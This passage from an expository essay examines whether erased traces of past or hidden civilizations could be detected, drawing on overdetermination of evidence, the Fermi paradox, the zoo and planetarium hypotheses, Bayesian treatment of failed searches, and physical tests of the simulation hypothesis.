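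Suppose the inquirer starts out thinking it equally likely that she had no predecessors and that an industrial civilization flourished 50 million years ago. She searches the rocks and finds nothing conclusive. If such a civilization would have left her a 90% chance of finding something, her credence in it falls from 50% to about 9%. If the chance was only 5%, her credence falls to about 49%. She can work out which figure is nearer the truth by studying how quickly metal rusts and plastic breaks down. Natural loss differs from deception in this respect, since these experiments can't show her how thorough a fabricator is.

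Schmidt and Frank strongly doubt that any such civilization existed. They warn that people could fit an imagined civilization to almost any observation, and that a lack of other explanations does not make a civilization likely. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, accepts their conclusion about objects and fossils. It suggests looking for microplastics in deep layers and for odd structures that large mines might have left. It recommends that searches for signs of visitors from elsewhere concentrate on periods when other stars passed close to the Sun.

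### How many traces an event leaves

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, gives a reason to think that evidence of the past is harder to erase than these two cases might suggest. He imagines that Richard Nixon presses the button for a nuclear attack, and that the signal then miraculously vanishes on its way to the rockets. There is no war, but Nixon's fingerprint is on the button, a tape has recorded the click, the wire is slightly warm, and light carrying an image of his finger has left through the window. To make the world exactly as it would have been if he had never pressed the button, each of these traces would need its own miracle, because cooling the wire, for example, would not erase the tape.

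Lewis concludes that an event typically leaves very many separate sets of traces, each of which is enough, given the laws of nature, to establish that the event happened. A forger might fake one trace, but the set can also include evidence that nobody could have faked it. An event rarely has so many separate sets of causes that are each enough to bring it about. Lewis calls this difference the asymmetry of overdetermination, and he allows that it may not hold everywhere in space and time.

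*Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (Cleland 2002) uses the asymmetry to defend geology, palaeontology and other sciences of the past. Henry Gee, an editor at *Nature*, had called historical hypotheses unscientific because nobody can test them by experiment. Cleland replies that researchers can look for a "smoking gun", a trace that one hypothesis explains much better than its rivals. Rocks from the end of the age of dinosaurs contain about thirty times the normal amount of iridium, a metal more common in asteroids than in the Earth's crust. They also contain quartz with damage otherwise found only in impact craters and at nuclear test sites. Cleland argues that if the iridium had been missing, other traces would still have shown that an asteroid struck.

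She compares the scientist to a detective. A perfect crime is hard to commit because the criminal has to remove every footprint, fingerprint and flake of skin separately, and one oversight may be enough to convict him. Preventing the crime is much easier, since he only has to refrain from committing it.

A fabricator faces the same difficulty. Keeping other agents off the inquirer's continent would be far easier than cleaning up after they had lived there. The cleanup also leaves traces, such as the tracks of whoever hauled earth to the quarry, and the fabricator must remove those too. Erosion leaves traces as well, but they are not evidence of other agents, because a world without them would also show erosion.

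However, Lewis's claim is of limited use to the inquirer, because he counts traces that are too small, scattered or complicated for any detective to read. The light that left Nixon's window is still a trace, but nobody on Earth can overtake it. The fabricator can ignore such traces and deal only with the ones the inquirer could find and understand. Cleland's defence of historical science therefore needs the stronger claim that enough traces are within researchers' reach. She accepts that traces fade and may eventually vanish. One of her examples of a smoking gun is the microwave glow from the Big Bang, which persuaded astronomers in the 1960s. According to Krauss and Scherrer, it will one day be undetectable.

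In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Elga objects that even a full set of traces does not guarantee that the event happened. In his example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00. By 8:05 there is a cooked egg, she remembers cracking it, and a neighbour has the scene on videotape. Shifting a few molecules in the pan at 8:05 and calculating backwards with the laws of mechanics gives a completely different past, because the true one depended on the exact motions of huge numbers of molecules. In the new past, Gretta never cracked the egg. A puddle of rotten slime in the pan gradually became fresher and warmer until it looked like a newly cooked egg, and her memory and the videotape formed in equally strange ways.

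This history obeys the laws of mechanics, but it requires what Elga describes as an apparent "finely tuned conspiracy" of particles. His objection supports the first premise on its weak reading but gives little support to the strong one, since no fabricator could direct every molecule. The inquirer can still treat a cooked egg as excellent evidence that someone cracked one.

### How traces decay

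The philosopher Derek Turner has stressed that many natural processes destroy information about the past, so that some questions about it may have no answer that anyone can find. Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, study this loss mathematically. They measure it with mutual information, which is how much, on average, one learns about a past state X by observing a present state Y:

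I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum covers every pair of states. It is zero if the past and the present are independent, and positive otherwise.

Consider a system that moves between a fixed number of states with constant probabilities. It can get from any state to any other, it does not move in a strict cycle, and its next state depends only on its current one. A standard theorem implies that the mutual information between its past and its present falls towards zero at an exponential rate. Suppose, for example, that a system has two states and a 10% chance of switching each century. The chance that it is now in the same state as t centuries ago is

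½ + ½ × 0.8ᵗ

After one century this is 90%, so the present state is good evidence about the past one. After ten centuries it is about 55%, and after fifty it is almost exactly 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Not every process behaves like this. If a genetic variant spreads through a whole population and no mutation ever brings back the alternative, the present retains some information about the distant past forever. In some other processes, all the information disappears within a finite time.

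Information disappears especially fast when a process leads to the same result from many starting points. Sober and Steel cite Darwin's observation that useful traits are poor evidence of ancestry. Whales and fish, for example, both have fins only because fins help animals swim. The fabricator relies on such a process when he turns quarries into grassy hollows, since hollows can form in many ways.

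Copying has the opposite effect. When a lineage splits, each branch carries its own evidence about the common ancestor, so living organisms may reveal more about an ancient ancestor than about a recent one with fewer descendants. As Sober and Steel note, mathematicians have worked out exactly how much branching is needed to preserve this information when a trait has two possible states. If each lineage has a 10% chance of switching states per century, the information survives indefinitely when the average number of branches per lineage each century, multiplied by 0.8², is greater than 1. With two branches, the product is 1.28, so the information survives. If a fabricator killed a random quarter of the branches each century, the average would fall to 1.5 and the product to 0.96. The information would then slowly vanish, even though many of the ancestor's descendants were still alive. So a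 fabricator with enough time does not always have to find every trace, provided the remaining ones are decaying.

Whether traces multiply faster than they decay depends on the event, how long ago it happened, and what one wants to know about it. Malaterre (2024), in *Overdetermination, underdetermination, and epistemic granularity in the historical sciences*, argues that the same evidence can seem more than enough or too little, depending on how detailed a claim it has to support. Geologists can be confident that an asteroid struck 65 million years ago without knowing what the weather was like that morning. A burglar can escape arrest by hiding only who he is, but the fabricator has to hide that anyone was ever there, which far more traces could reveal.

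Scientists can also learn about an event that left no legible trace of its own by working out how it depended on other events. Currie's *Hot-Blooded Gluttons* gives the example of sauropods, the giant long-necked dinosaurs. If they were warm-blooded, they must have eaten enormous amounts, because warm-blooded animals need so much energy. So a fabricator who had removed every hearth and tool would also have to consider what the inquirer could work out from what he left. If she found that the large animals on one island after another had died out within a few centuries, with no change in the climate, she might suspect hunters even without finding any weapons.

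## Hidden civilizations as a scientific hypothesis

Astronomers have searched for signals from other civilizations since 1960 without finding any, and some scientists have published a version of ERASED as a possible explanation. Their papers estimate things that philosophers usually leave out, such as how much energy a fabricator would need and which traces he could not hide.

### The missing neighbours

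In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where is everybody?" In *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, Crawford (2026) credits David Viewing with first setting out the paradox behind the question, in 1975. Planets are common, the laws of chemistry are the same everywhere, and life appeared early in Earth's history, so life ought to be common too. The average rocky planet in the Galaxy is about 7 billion years old. If technology usually takes as long to develop as it did here, other civilizations should on average be 2.5 billion years ahead of ours.

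Radio silence today is only weak evidence against extraterrestrial civilizations. Crawford considers a very optimistic case in which one civilization arises in the Galaxy every year and each lasts 1,000 years. About 1,000 would exist now, or one for every hundred million stars, and the nearest would probably be several thousand light-years away. Astronomers could easily have missed them all. But about ten billion civilizations would have arisen over the Galaxy's history, and a ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light can cross the Galaxy in about 10 million years. It is therefore strange that none of them took over the Earth, where life has evolved for billions of years without obvious interference.

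### The zoo and the planetarium

In 1973 John Ball proposed the zoo hypothesis, that other civilizations know about us and hide from us. *Aliens on Earth* (2012) lists several versions that Ball discussed. In the main one, a single species or a galactic authority has declared the Earth off limits. In others, a few alien scientists study us discreetly, meddle occasionally, or treat all life on Earth as a laboratory experiment.

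The zookeepers have an easier task than the inquirer's fabricator because they mostly have to keep away, while he has to clean up after agents who have already left traces. As Cleland points out about the perfect crime, it is difficult to erase every trace of an event.

Their motive is harder to explain. *Oumuamua Is Not a Probe Sent to our Solar System by an Alien Civilization* (2021) objects that the hypothesis puts humans at the centre of events, since for most of the Earth's history there would have been no point in "hiding from microbes, dinosaurs, fish, and trees". Visitors in that period could have built whatever they liked, and later zookeepers would have had to clear it away. One reply is Martyn Fogg's interdict hypothesis of 1987, in which advanced civilizations value information above everything else. Such visitors would have a reason to leave even a planet without intelligent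 life alone, because interference would spoil what they could learn from it.

In *The Planetarium Hypothesis*, the science fiction writer Stephen Baxter (2001) suggests that we may live in an artificial universe, perhaps a kind of virtual reality, designed to make us think that the real one is empty. This fabrication would be more extensive than the zoo, because its builders would have to produce even the stars, which the zookeepers leave as they are.

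### What a planetarium would cost

Baxter used physics to estimate how large a perfect simulation could be. He classified its builders using a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev introduced in 1964, which ranks civilizations by whether they can use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. *Paragon*, one attendee's notes from an April 2001 science fiction convention, records the figures Baxter gave in a talk there.

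| Energy the builder commands | Radius of the largest perfect simulation |
|---|---|
| A planet's | 100 km |
| A star's | 6,000 km |
| A galaxy's | 100 astronomical units |
| The whole universe's | 100 light-years |

A builder with a star's energy could just about simulate the Earth. One with a galaxy's energy could simulate a region reaching well beyond Neptune, so Baxter concludes that such a builder could contain our present civilization. No conceivable builder could contain a single human culture about 100 light-years across.

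The limit comes from the amount of information a perfect simulation needs. If no measurement is ever to reveal a difference, the builder has to reproduce everything that anyone inside could measure, down to the states of atoms. Physics limits how much information a piece of matter can hold. According to the Bekenstein bound, a system with total energy E (including the energy equivalent to its mass) that fits inside a sphere of radius R holds at most

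2πER / (ħc ln 2) bits

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. For a hydrogen atom this comes to about half a megabyte, close to the figure of a megabyte that Baxter gave in his talk. Thermodynamics then puts a price on processing the information. Erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The more matter the builder has to simulate, the more energy he needs, and at some size he runs out.

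Exploring therefore makes a perfect planetarium harder to run. More blank surveys could not shift the inquirer's odds of EMPTY to ERASED, but people who spread across 100 light-years and kept comparing observations could, because a perfect planetarium that size is impossible. They would have to stay in contact, since a builder might manage several small simulations whose inhabitants never compared observations. Crossing that distance at 1% of the speed of light would take 10,000 years.

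Baxter saw two ways around this limit. First, the builders may have falsified the constants of physics. If the true value of Boltzmann's constant differs from the one we measure, all his estimates are wrong. Birch raised a similar objection to the simulation argument. Second, the builders could use an imperfect planetarium, simulating in detail only what someone is looking at or using taboos to discourage people from travelling. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox VII* adds that the builders might have chosen physical laws that keep us at home, such as the limit on the speed of travel.

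A responsive fabricator could therefore save most of the energy. The spacecraft Voyager 1 passed 100 astronomical units in 2006, but this does little to refute the planetarium hypothesis, because a builder could fake the probe's radio signals without simulating everything around it. Baxter's estimates exclude only a perfect simulation of a large region. They do not restrict the inquirer's fabricator, who works among real mountains and has to produce only the gaps.

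### Whether everyone would keep the rule

The zoo hypothesis needs much less energy, but if the Galaxy contains many civilizations, they must all cooperate in leaving us alone. Baxter remarked that a single trespasser would break the cordon, and he asked why we see no signs of the civilizations beyond it.

Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024) quotes the astrobiologists Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch on how hard it would be for many civilizations to stay hidden from us. Civilizations that evolved independently would all have to agree on the same rules, and might have had to keep them for billions of years. Stars also orbit the Galaxy at different rates, so the Earth's neighbours change over time and each new one would have to comply. If each civilization had a 99% chance of keeping the rules, independently of the others, the chance that all of them did would be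 37% for 100 civilizations and about 0.004% for 1,000.

Multiplying like this is valid only if the civilizations decide independently. They might not if the first civilization to spread through the Galaxy imposed its rules on all later ones, an idea that goes back to Ronald Bracewell. But that civilization would have to keep control for a very long time or hand it on. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) argues that the hypothesis is strong only if control passes from one civilization to the next without interruption. Amri Wandel suggests that if aliens care only about technological societies, they have had to hide for a few thousand years at most, and perhaps only a few hundred. A shorter period makes the agreement easier to keep, but it doesn't explain why nobody settled here earlier.

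In a 2026 paper, Crawford says he thinks deliberate hiding is the most plausible way to reconcile a crowded Galaxy with the lack of evidence for other civilizations. But he sees no reason why many civilizations would all follow the same rules, so he concludes that the Galaxy is probably not crowded. He suspects that one of the biological steps, such as the origin of life or the evolution of intelligence, is extremely improbable.

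This also affects ERASED's prior. A stronger expectation of others favours ERASED over EMPTY as long as the chance that someone has removed all their traces stays the same. But that chance falls if we expect others because there should be a great many of them, since each additional civilization has to hide or be silenced by someone else. The objection is weakest when there are only one or two others, and the inquirer's story requires only one.

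### Telling hiding from absence

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024), in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations down to the zoo...*, reduce the possible answers to Fermi's question to two. Either technological civilizations are extremely rare or absent in the Galaxy, or they exist and are deliberately hiding. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch think humanity may be able to tell which within fifty years if it keeps exploring space. This is surprising, because we would find no sign of a civilization that hid well, just as if it did not exist.

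They answer that some things are hard to hide. All machinery gives off waste heat, which astronomers can look for with infrared telescopes. A Galaxy full of civilizations would also contain many planets with life, and zookeepers would have difficulty disguising them all.

Space debris may be the most promising evidence. Alexey Arkhipov pointed out in the 1990s that any civilization that works in space will produce a great deal of debris, even if it never leaves its own planetary system. Starlight pushes the smallest pieces out into the Galaxy, where some drift into other systems. Crawford suggests searching the Moon's soil for specks of unusual alloys about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Zookeepers could keep ships away from the Earth, but they may be unable to stop dust. The lunar soil has also collected material for billions of years, so the civilizations that produced the specks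 need not have existed at the same time as us.

Finding such specks would show that other civilizations had existed, but not that any are still alive or hiding. It would also make the lack of other traces harder to explain. If the search finds nothing, how much that counts against the zoo hypothesis depends on how much dust the hypothesis predicts. Suppose a zoo run by many civilizations would leave detectable specks with a probability of 0.8. Finding none would then cut the odds of such a zoo, relative to an empty Galaxy, to a fifth of what they were. A zoo run by one careful civilization might leave almost no dust, so the same result would hardly change its odds.

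Inhabited planets may not settle the question either. If astronomers find many planets with rich plant and animal life but no visible technology, the inhabitants may be hiding it, or complex life may very seldom develop it. Crawford grants that the original ambiguity would then remain, and that resolving it may take interstellar probes, which he leaves to future generations. His 2026 paper describes a programme of exploration lasting decades and perhaps centuries, which makes the forecast of fifty years look optimistic.

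Other scientists have tried to get the zookeepers to reveal themselves. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) discusses inviting any civilization already watching us to get in touch, and describes a website set up to invite aliens to reply by e-mail. A reply would be conclusive, but silence counts only against zookeepers who are waiting for an invitation, and in Ball's strict version of the hypothesis they have no reason to accept one.

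*On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) separates a testable zoo hypothesis from an untestable one. In the testable version, alien objects are in the asteroid belt or elsewhere nearby, and we have not noticed them because space is so large. The paper counts any deliberate concealment as untestable and calls it a distraction from scientific discussion. That is correct for concealment that leaves nothing we could find, but it is too sweeping as a general claim, since a civilization that hides deliberately can do it badly, and Arkhipov's dust could expose it.

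### How much a failed search counts

Kipping and Wright (2023), in *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, calculate how strongly a failed search counts against life elsewhere. Suppose astronomers examine N planets and find no life on any of them. One hypothesis is that no such planet has life. The other is that some fraction f of them do, where every value of f between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the search never misses life and never gives a false alarm, the first hypothesis makes N blanks certain. The second gives them a probability of

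∫₀¹ (1 − f)ᴺ df = 1 / (N + 1)

One null result halves the odds that there is life on some of these planets, and nine cut them to a tenth, which Kipping and Wright count as strong evidence against life there. A single detection would establish that there is life, because a perfect search gives no false alarms. No number of null results can reduce the odds to zero, so a negative conclusion is harder to establish than a positive one even when nobody is hiding.

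Real searches miss things. If the search detects life on only a proportion t of the planets that have it, the probability of N blanks under the second hypothesis becomes

[1 − (1 − t)ᴺ⁺¹] / [(N + 1)t]

If t is 0.01, nine blanks reduce the odds of life by only about 4%, and it takes 999 blanks to cut them to a tenth. As t approaches zero, the expression approaches 1 for any number of searches, so blanks have no effect. Kipping and Wright call such an experiment "impotent", and argue that a search for aliens who can always avoid detection is one because its t is zero.

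Astronomers also cannot just assume a small value such as 0.01, because the value depends on how evasive the aliens are, which nobody knows before finding any. The inquirer has the same problem with her fabricator. She can test how well her receiver detects a transmitter of a given strength, but not how well it detects someone who is trying to evade it.

A hypothesis can also survive many blank searches without any hiding if it predicts very few positives. In Crawford's optimistic example, one star in a hundred million has a living civilization. A perfect search of 1,000 randomly chosen stars would have a 99.999% chance of finding nothing, and astronomers would have to search about 230 million stars without success to cut the odds of the hypothesis to a tenth of their starting value. Blank searches would eventually count against this hypothesis, but they would never count against perfectly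 hidden aliens, even if astronomers searched every star in the Galaxy.

Kipping and Wright recommend searching for anything that known natural processes and earthly life cannot explain. Astronomers can measure how reliable such a search is without guessing how aliens behave. A positive result could still come from either aliens or an unknown process. Astronomers could favour aliens at odds of ten to one only if they began with a probability below about 9% that an unknown process was responsible. This is a sensible way to avoid false discoveries, but it doesn't help against a fabricator who makes everything look natural.

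### Whether scientists avoid the idea for bad reasons

*The extraterrestrial hypothesis* (Lane, 2025) concerns the hypothesis that an alien civilization is active on Earth today. Lane argues that academics treat this idea as taboo and that the taboo rests on faulty assumptions. If he is right, scientists could overlook a hidden civilization because of the taboo, even if that civilization left evidence.

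One of these assumptions is that nobody would travel so far only to hide. Lane replies that any rational agent wants to survive and needs information, whatever else it wants. An early civilization could send out probes that copy themselves. At 1% of the speed of light, they would spread from the centre of the Galaxy to its edge in about five million years. They could study each inhabited planet in secret and destroy its civilization before it became dangerous. Civilizations would not need to agree with one another, because the others would be dead, hiding or silently hunting as well.

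This is a good answer to the coordination objection, and it gives a fabricator a believable motive. But Lane has to adjust the motive to fit the facts. He points out that a civilization that cared only about its own safety would probably have destroyed us already, so he supposes that the aliens will keep collecting information until we become too dangerous. As with the scientists in Huemer's vat, each specific aim makes the hypothesis fit the evidence better but lowers its prior probability.

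Lane also rejects the argument that the unexplained reports of unidentified anomalous phenomena (the current official term for UFOs) probably have ordinary explanations because investigators have found such explanations for about 95% of reports. He says the reports have no common cause, so we can't learn anything about the unexplained ones from the explained ones. He is right that a thousand misidentified balloons do not prove that the next object is a balloon, but they do show how often people mistake ordinary things for extraordinary ones, which matters in judging any new report.

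His treatment of secret technology has a more serious problem. He imagines an event that must have been either secret human technology (99% probability) or aliens (1%). He assumes that any secret technology becomes public within 30 years, and that the chance of this grows steadily. After 20 years without disclosure, he cuts the 99% to 33%, a third of its value, and assigns the remaining 67% to aliens.

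Bayes's rule gives a different result. The likelihood of 20 years without disclosure is one third if the event was secret technology and 1 if it was aliens. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.33 and 0.01, so the posterior for aliens is 0.01 / 0.34, or about 3%.

After 30 years, Lane's calculation rules out secret technology, and aliens become certain only because it includes no third hypothesis. Suppose instead that the priors are 90% for secret technology, 9.9% for a mistake by observers or instruments, and 0.1% for aliens. After 30 years, the probability of a mistake is 99% and that of aliens is 1%. Lane does require investigators to confirm that an event happened as reported and to look thoroughly for other explanations, but they would have to exclude mistakes almost completely before aliens became the likelier explanation. Leaving out mistakes would make someone too confident that aliens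 exist, just as leaving out ERASED made the inquirer too confident that she was alone.

Lane's main example shows how hard it is to rule out mistakes. In November 2004, radar operators with the aircraft carrier Nimitz reported an object that dropped from 28,000 feet to sea level in 0.78 seconds. Four Navy flyers then saw a smooth, white, wingless object, 40 to 50 feet long, which shot out of sight. Lane gives reasons for rejecting several explanations, including a radar malfunction, a submarine and an experimental drone. But the Navy has released none of the radar data and only part of the video, so nobody outside the Navy can check the measurements. Kipping and Wright add that we cannot measure how often observers make false reports by testing them where there are no aliens, because if aliens might be anywhere in our skies, we know of no such place.

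Stanisław Lem described a less obvious bias in his novel *Fiasco*. His astronomers treat every signal as natural unless it is clearly artificial, and the more theories they have, the harder it is for any signal to qualify as artificial. Crawford takes this seriously but doubts that it explains why we have found no sign of aliens, since many alien activities would be unmistakable and some aliens would probably want us to notice them. Lem's rule would do more harm if aliens disguised their work as natural, as the inquirer's fabricator does when he turns quarries into hollows.

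Lane is right that the arrival of an alien probe would break no known law of physics, and that scientists should not assume they know what aliens want. Anyone who gives the hypothesis a probability of exactly zero can never learn that it is true, and Kipping and Wright call such a person a "dogmatic experimenter". But assigning zero would be a failure to apply empirical method, and a scientist can avoid it while still thinking the hypothesis very improbable. Crawford, for example, finds no persuasive evidence that any of the reported phenomena are alien, but still thinks scientists should study them. For the Nimitz case, that would mean getting the radar data.

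## Tests that might expose a fabrication from inside

Astronomers who look for hidden civilizations have to wait for one to make a mistake, but the inquirer might do better with an experiment whose result no fabricator could fake. If such an experiment exists, premise 1 is false, because the fabricator cannot give her every observation she would have if she were alone. Philosophers and physicists have mostly designed such experiments to test stranger possibilities, such as that the universe is a computer program, but some of their ideas apply to her case.

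### Three experiments against solipsism

Radical solipsism is the view that nothing exists except one's own conscious experience, not even an unconscious part of one's mind. Schwitzgebel and Moore, in *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World*, try to refute it with three experiments in which Schwitzgebel was the subject. He allowed himself to rely on logic, ordinary scientific reasoning, awareness of his own experiences, and memories formed since the experiments began. He looked for events in his experience that his conscious mind could not have produced.

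He started with prime numbers. A spreadsheet generated 20 numbers between 1,000 and 4,000, none divisible by 2, 3 or 5. He spent about two seconds guessing whether each was prime, had the spreadsheet display its answers, and then worked out the correct answers by hand. The spreadsheet's answers matched his calculations for 19 numbers, and his guesses matched for 11. When he repeated the test with Roman numerals, the scores were 19 and 13. He later found that the spreadsheet's two apparent errors were mistakes in his own calculations. If only his conscious mind existed, the spreadsheet's instant answers should have been no more accurate than his instant guesses.

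The next experiment tested whether anything could retain information that Schwitzgebel had forgotten. Moore read him a list of 20 three-digit numbers twice, and Schwitzgebel could recall only seven. Moore then showed him what was supposedly the same list and said he had made it from the digits of 1/2012 after the initial zeros. Schwitzgebel confirmed that the displayed list followed this rule. The seven numbers he remembered also followed it, which would be very unlikely if the original list had come from somewhere else. Even if Moore could have picked from a billion simple rules afterwards, the chance of such a match was about one in a million. Schwitzgebel concluded that something had preserved the other 13 numbers while he had no memory of them. A list of letters taken from Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech gave a similar result.

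Finally, he played 20 games of fast chess against Moore and lost 17, with one stalemate. He was trying to win, and solipsism implies that no better player existed, so he should not have lost much more than half of the decisive games.

A solipsist can reply that experiences follow laws of their own. When Schwitzgebel seems to move his eyes left, the scene seems to shift right, and perhaps nothing outside his experience explains this regularity. Schwitzgebel and Moore accept that such laws are possible, but the prime number result would need a much odder one. It would have to distinguish numerals that stand for primes, such as 1867 and 3023, from those that don't, such as 1387, though nothing in their appearance marks the difference. An unconscious part of his mind might have done the arithmetic or chosen the winning moves, but then something exists besides his conscious experience, and radical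 solipsism is still false.

This is a good argument against solipsism, but it does not count against fabrication. Schwitzgebel and Moore say that the external thing could be material, divine or "an evil demon", as long as it can support intelligence. Moore adds in a footnote that the experiments give him no comparable reason to believe in Schwitzgebel, because Schwitzgebel kept losing to him.

The first two experiments would teach the inquirer little, because she already believes in rocks and rain. If she built a calculating machine, it would find primes faster than she could, and marks she carved in a stone would outlast her memory of them. Both results would occur under EMPTY and under ERASED. Chess is more useful because it needs an opponent. If the puppet that visits her in the evenings beat her in 17 games out of 20, she could infer that something outside her reasons better than she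 does. That might be the fabricator or a machine he had built. She would still not know whether the puppet had a mind, but she would have strong evidence that she had not always been alone.

An inquirer could make a move in a board game and leave the board out overnight. A good reply in the morning would expose a fabricator. But a fabricator who wanted her to think she was alone would never play, so she would learn almost nothing from an untouched board. She would expect to find it untouched whether she was alone or the fabricator was hiding.

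### Looking for a grid in the sky

Physicists already simulate tiny pieces of the universe. To calculate the effects of the strong force, which binds atomic nuclei, they replace continuous space and time with a grid of points in a region a few femtometres across. A femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres, a little less than the width of a proton. Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, ask what we would notice if someone had simulated our whole universe this way. They assume that the grid is cubic and that the builders used the simplest version of the method, without the corrections physicists can add to reduce its errors.

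A cubic grid has preferred directions, because moving along an edge is different from moving along a diagonal. Slow particles hardly show the difference, but it grows with energy. For particles such as photons, the grid changes the relation between energy and momentum to

sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bk₁/2) + sin²(bk₂/2) + sin²(bk₃/2) + (bm/2)²

Here b is the distance between grid points, E the particle's energy, m its mass, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ its momentum along the three axes, in units where the speed of light and ħ equal 1. When b is very small compared with the particle's wavelength, the equation becomes the usual E² = k² + m², which depends on the total momentum k but not on its direction. No squared sine can exceed 1, so the grid sets a maximum energy. For a massless particle moving along an axis, only one of the sines contributes, and the maximum is about 1.8/b. Along the diagonal of a grid cube,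 all three contribute, and the maximum is about 2.6/b.

The most energetic particles available for this test are cosmic rays, mostly protons and other nuclei that reach the Earth from space. Their numbers fall off sharply at very high energies. The usual explanation is that protons above a threshold collide with the microwave glow left over from the Big Bang and lose energy on the way. *The Search for Technosignatures* puts this threshold at about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts. A coarse grid could not carry particles that energetic. Beane and colleagues set 1/b roughly equal to the energy at which the rays fall off, and conclude that the spacing b can be at most about 10⁻¹² femtometres, around a trillionth of the width of a proton. Equivalently, 1/b must be at least about 10¹¹ GeV. Other precision measurements, such as those of the electron's magnetism, give limits at least 250 times weaker.

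If the grid spacing were close to this limit, the highest-energy cosmic rays would arrive unevenly, in a pattern across the sky with the symmetry of a cube. If the spacing were much smaller, collisions with the cosmic microwave background would slow the protons before they reached energies at which the grid mattered. An even distribution therefore rules out only a coarse grid.

Beane and colleagues admit that their assumption about methods that need little computation is doubtful. Physicists can already correct for most grid effects, so only the very earliest simulations of universes would probably lack such corrections. They still think detection is possible in principle, because builders with finite resources cannot make the grid spacing zero. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) objects that a uniform grid across the whole observable universe would be absurdly wasteful. He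 expects builders to use rough models of people's surroundings and add detail where necessary, in which case there may be no grid to find.

### The energy needed to simulate the Earth

Another approach is to show that running the simulation would take more energy than anyone could supply. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Vazza (2025) combines a limit on how much information a region can hold with the minimum energy needed to process each bit, much as Baxter did for the planetarium. He considers three simulations.

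| What the builder simulates | Information in bits | Energy to store it |
|---|---|---|
| The visible universe in full detail | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | About 3 × 10³⁰ times all the energy in the visible universe |
| The Earth in full detail | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | About what converting a whole star cluster into energy would release |
| The Earth in low detail | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | About what the Sun gives off in two minutes |

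Full detail means resolving everything down to the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Simulating the Earth at that resolution would need roughly the same energy again at every step, and a million steps would use the energy equivalent of the Milky Way's entire mass.

The low-detail version is the most realistic, and its resolution depends on what people can measure. Cosmic rays, the most energetic particles we detect, reach only the air and the ground, so they alone would not force a builder to simulate the Earth's interior in fine detail. But neutrinos pass through the whole planet, and observatories have detected some with energies of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts. Vazza therefore requires the simulation to resolve their wavelength, about 10⁻²³ metres, throughout the Earth. A fairly advanced civilization could store that much data.

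Such a neutrino is difficult to simulate quickly because the simulation must advance in steps of about 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, the time light takes to cross one wavelength. Even a black hole, in theory the fastest possible computer, would need roughly 1.3 million to 100 million years to simulate one second. Splitting the work among many processors does not help, because each gets less energy and runs more slowly. Quantum computers would face the same limits.

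People inside the simulation would not notice how slowly it ran, because their clocks and thoughts would slow down with it. But even at the faster of these speeds, one simulated day would take more than 100 billion years, several times the present age of the universe. If a simulated Earth had to track every neutrino, nobody in a universe like ours could have run the simulation for long.

Several replies deny that it has to. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper, and their accompanying essay, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, argues that a builder has to simulate only what people experience. It quotes Bostrom's 2003 paper, which had already said that a simulation could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and fill in small details when someone looked. *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis*, a biology-inspired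 2026 preprint, similarly proposes a simulation that computes results only when an observer needs them. In April, Vazza (2026) joked that the two sides could go on telling each other "you miss the point" forever, and said he stood by his conclusion.

Vazza granted that the resources needed to simulate a single mind pose no obvious problem, but he thought that once many people do experiments and compare notes, the builder soon needs a detailed model of the whole planet. The essay is right that he asserts this without showing it. A neutrino observatory records flashes of light, so a builder could produce suitable flashes without simulating any particle's path through the Earth. He would have to keep the results from different observatories consistent, but the resources he needed would depend on how many observations people made, not on the volume of the planet. Vazza's figures therefore rule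 out a faithful copy of the Earth in a universe like ours, but not a less detailed one that would still convince its inhabitants.

### What these tests assume about the builder

Like Baxter's figures, the energy estimates assume that the builder's universe has the same laws and constants as ours. To relax this assumption, Vazza generated a million imaginary universes, varying six constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity, over an enormous range. In some of them, a low-detail simulation of Earth could run in real time on the power of a nuclear reactor, with that power scaled to the universe's physics. He did not examine whether such universes could contain life. He thinks science cannot test the idea if the builder's laws are of an entirely different kind. He compares us to conscious characters in Pac-Man, who could never work out from their maze that gravity exists.

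The grid test depends less on the builder's constants but assumes something about his methods. A 2017 result by Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin relies on a similar assumption. They studied certain quantum systems that ordinary computers cannot simulate efficiently, and some news outlets reported the result as proof that we do not live in a simulation. Bostrom answers that the builders might have quantum computers, or might fake the measurements without simulating the systems.

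*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) tries to avoid assumptions about the builder's resources by arguing that a complete theory of physics must contain truths that no algorithm can establish, so no computer could reproduce the universe. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that this confuses proving things about a process with carrying it out. A computer can run a program one step at a time even if no general method could predict whether the program will stop. The first paper's argument would work only if physical change from one moment to the next required solving such an unsolvable problem, and nobody has found evidence that it does.

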